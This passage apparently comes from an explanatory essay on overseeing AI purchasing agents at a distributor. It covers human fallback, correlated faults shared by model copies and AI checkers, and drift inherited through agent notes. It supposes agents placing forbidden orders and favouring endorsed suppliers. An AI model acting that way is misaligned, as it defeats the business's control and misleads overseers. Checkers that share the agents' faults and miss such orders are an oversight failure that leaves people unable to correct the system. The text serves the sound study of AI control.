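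The distributor partly controls whether work can pause. *Who Can Say No?* compares agents with a power of attorney, which is a written, limited and revocable authority to act for someone else. The distributor could plan for withdrawal by keeping enough human buyers to handle its most important orders. If 5% of orders made up half its spending, its 50 buyers could place nearly all of those by hand while the agents continued with the small ones. A cap on order size would also limit the damage, whatever the agents preferred. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

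### When copies and correctors share a fault

A fault in one model can appear in every copy at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers this unlike anything in a workforce of independently minded employees. But shared faults are also easier to study and correct. Ten forbidden orders from ten copies of one model probably have the same cause, whereas each might need its own investigation if the models were different. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also question the common view that using one algorithm for every decision is harmful. They doubt, for example, that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere they apply.

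Copies with the same weights can behave differently because of their notes and records. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* cites a finding that models which resist direct pressure to drift can inherit drift when they continue a weaker agent's work. If a corrected purchasing agent takes over its predecessor's notes, it might keep favouring the same suppliers. The distributor may need to clean up those notes as well as replace the model.

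The correction process can also have the same fault as the AI worker, because developers now use AI to diagnose problems, write training examples and grade the results. Suppose an AI checker misses 20% of forbidden orders. If a second checker also missed 20%, and its errors were independent of the first's, both would miss only 4% of the orders. But if the second missed 80% of the orders that the first had missed, both would miss 16%.

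Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled the correct answers. This pattern was stronger among larger models and among models from the same company. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* adds that debate among agents scales poorly unless they draw on independent models, tools or evidence.

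Human reviewers may not solve this. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people will need more AI to review complex AI decisions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly argues that laws binding AI only move the question of alignment to whoever enforces them. If an AI grader decides whether the purchasing agents need correcting, the distributor's authority depends on that grader.

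An AI can sometimes help find a fault that it shares. OpenAI used Codex to trace the goblins, although the model behind Codex probably had the same habit. That worked because people had already told it which words to look for. A paid endorsement is harder to catch, because the checking model may find it as convincing as the purchasing agent did. The distributor could instead compare orders with a list of suppliers known to have paid for endorsements, which doesn't require judging how persuasive a page is.

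There is little direct evidence of how well such checks work in organisations staffed by AI. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different institutional rules. Researchers could give one group independent checkers and another group checkers built from the same model as the workers, then measure how many more faults the independent checkers caught.
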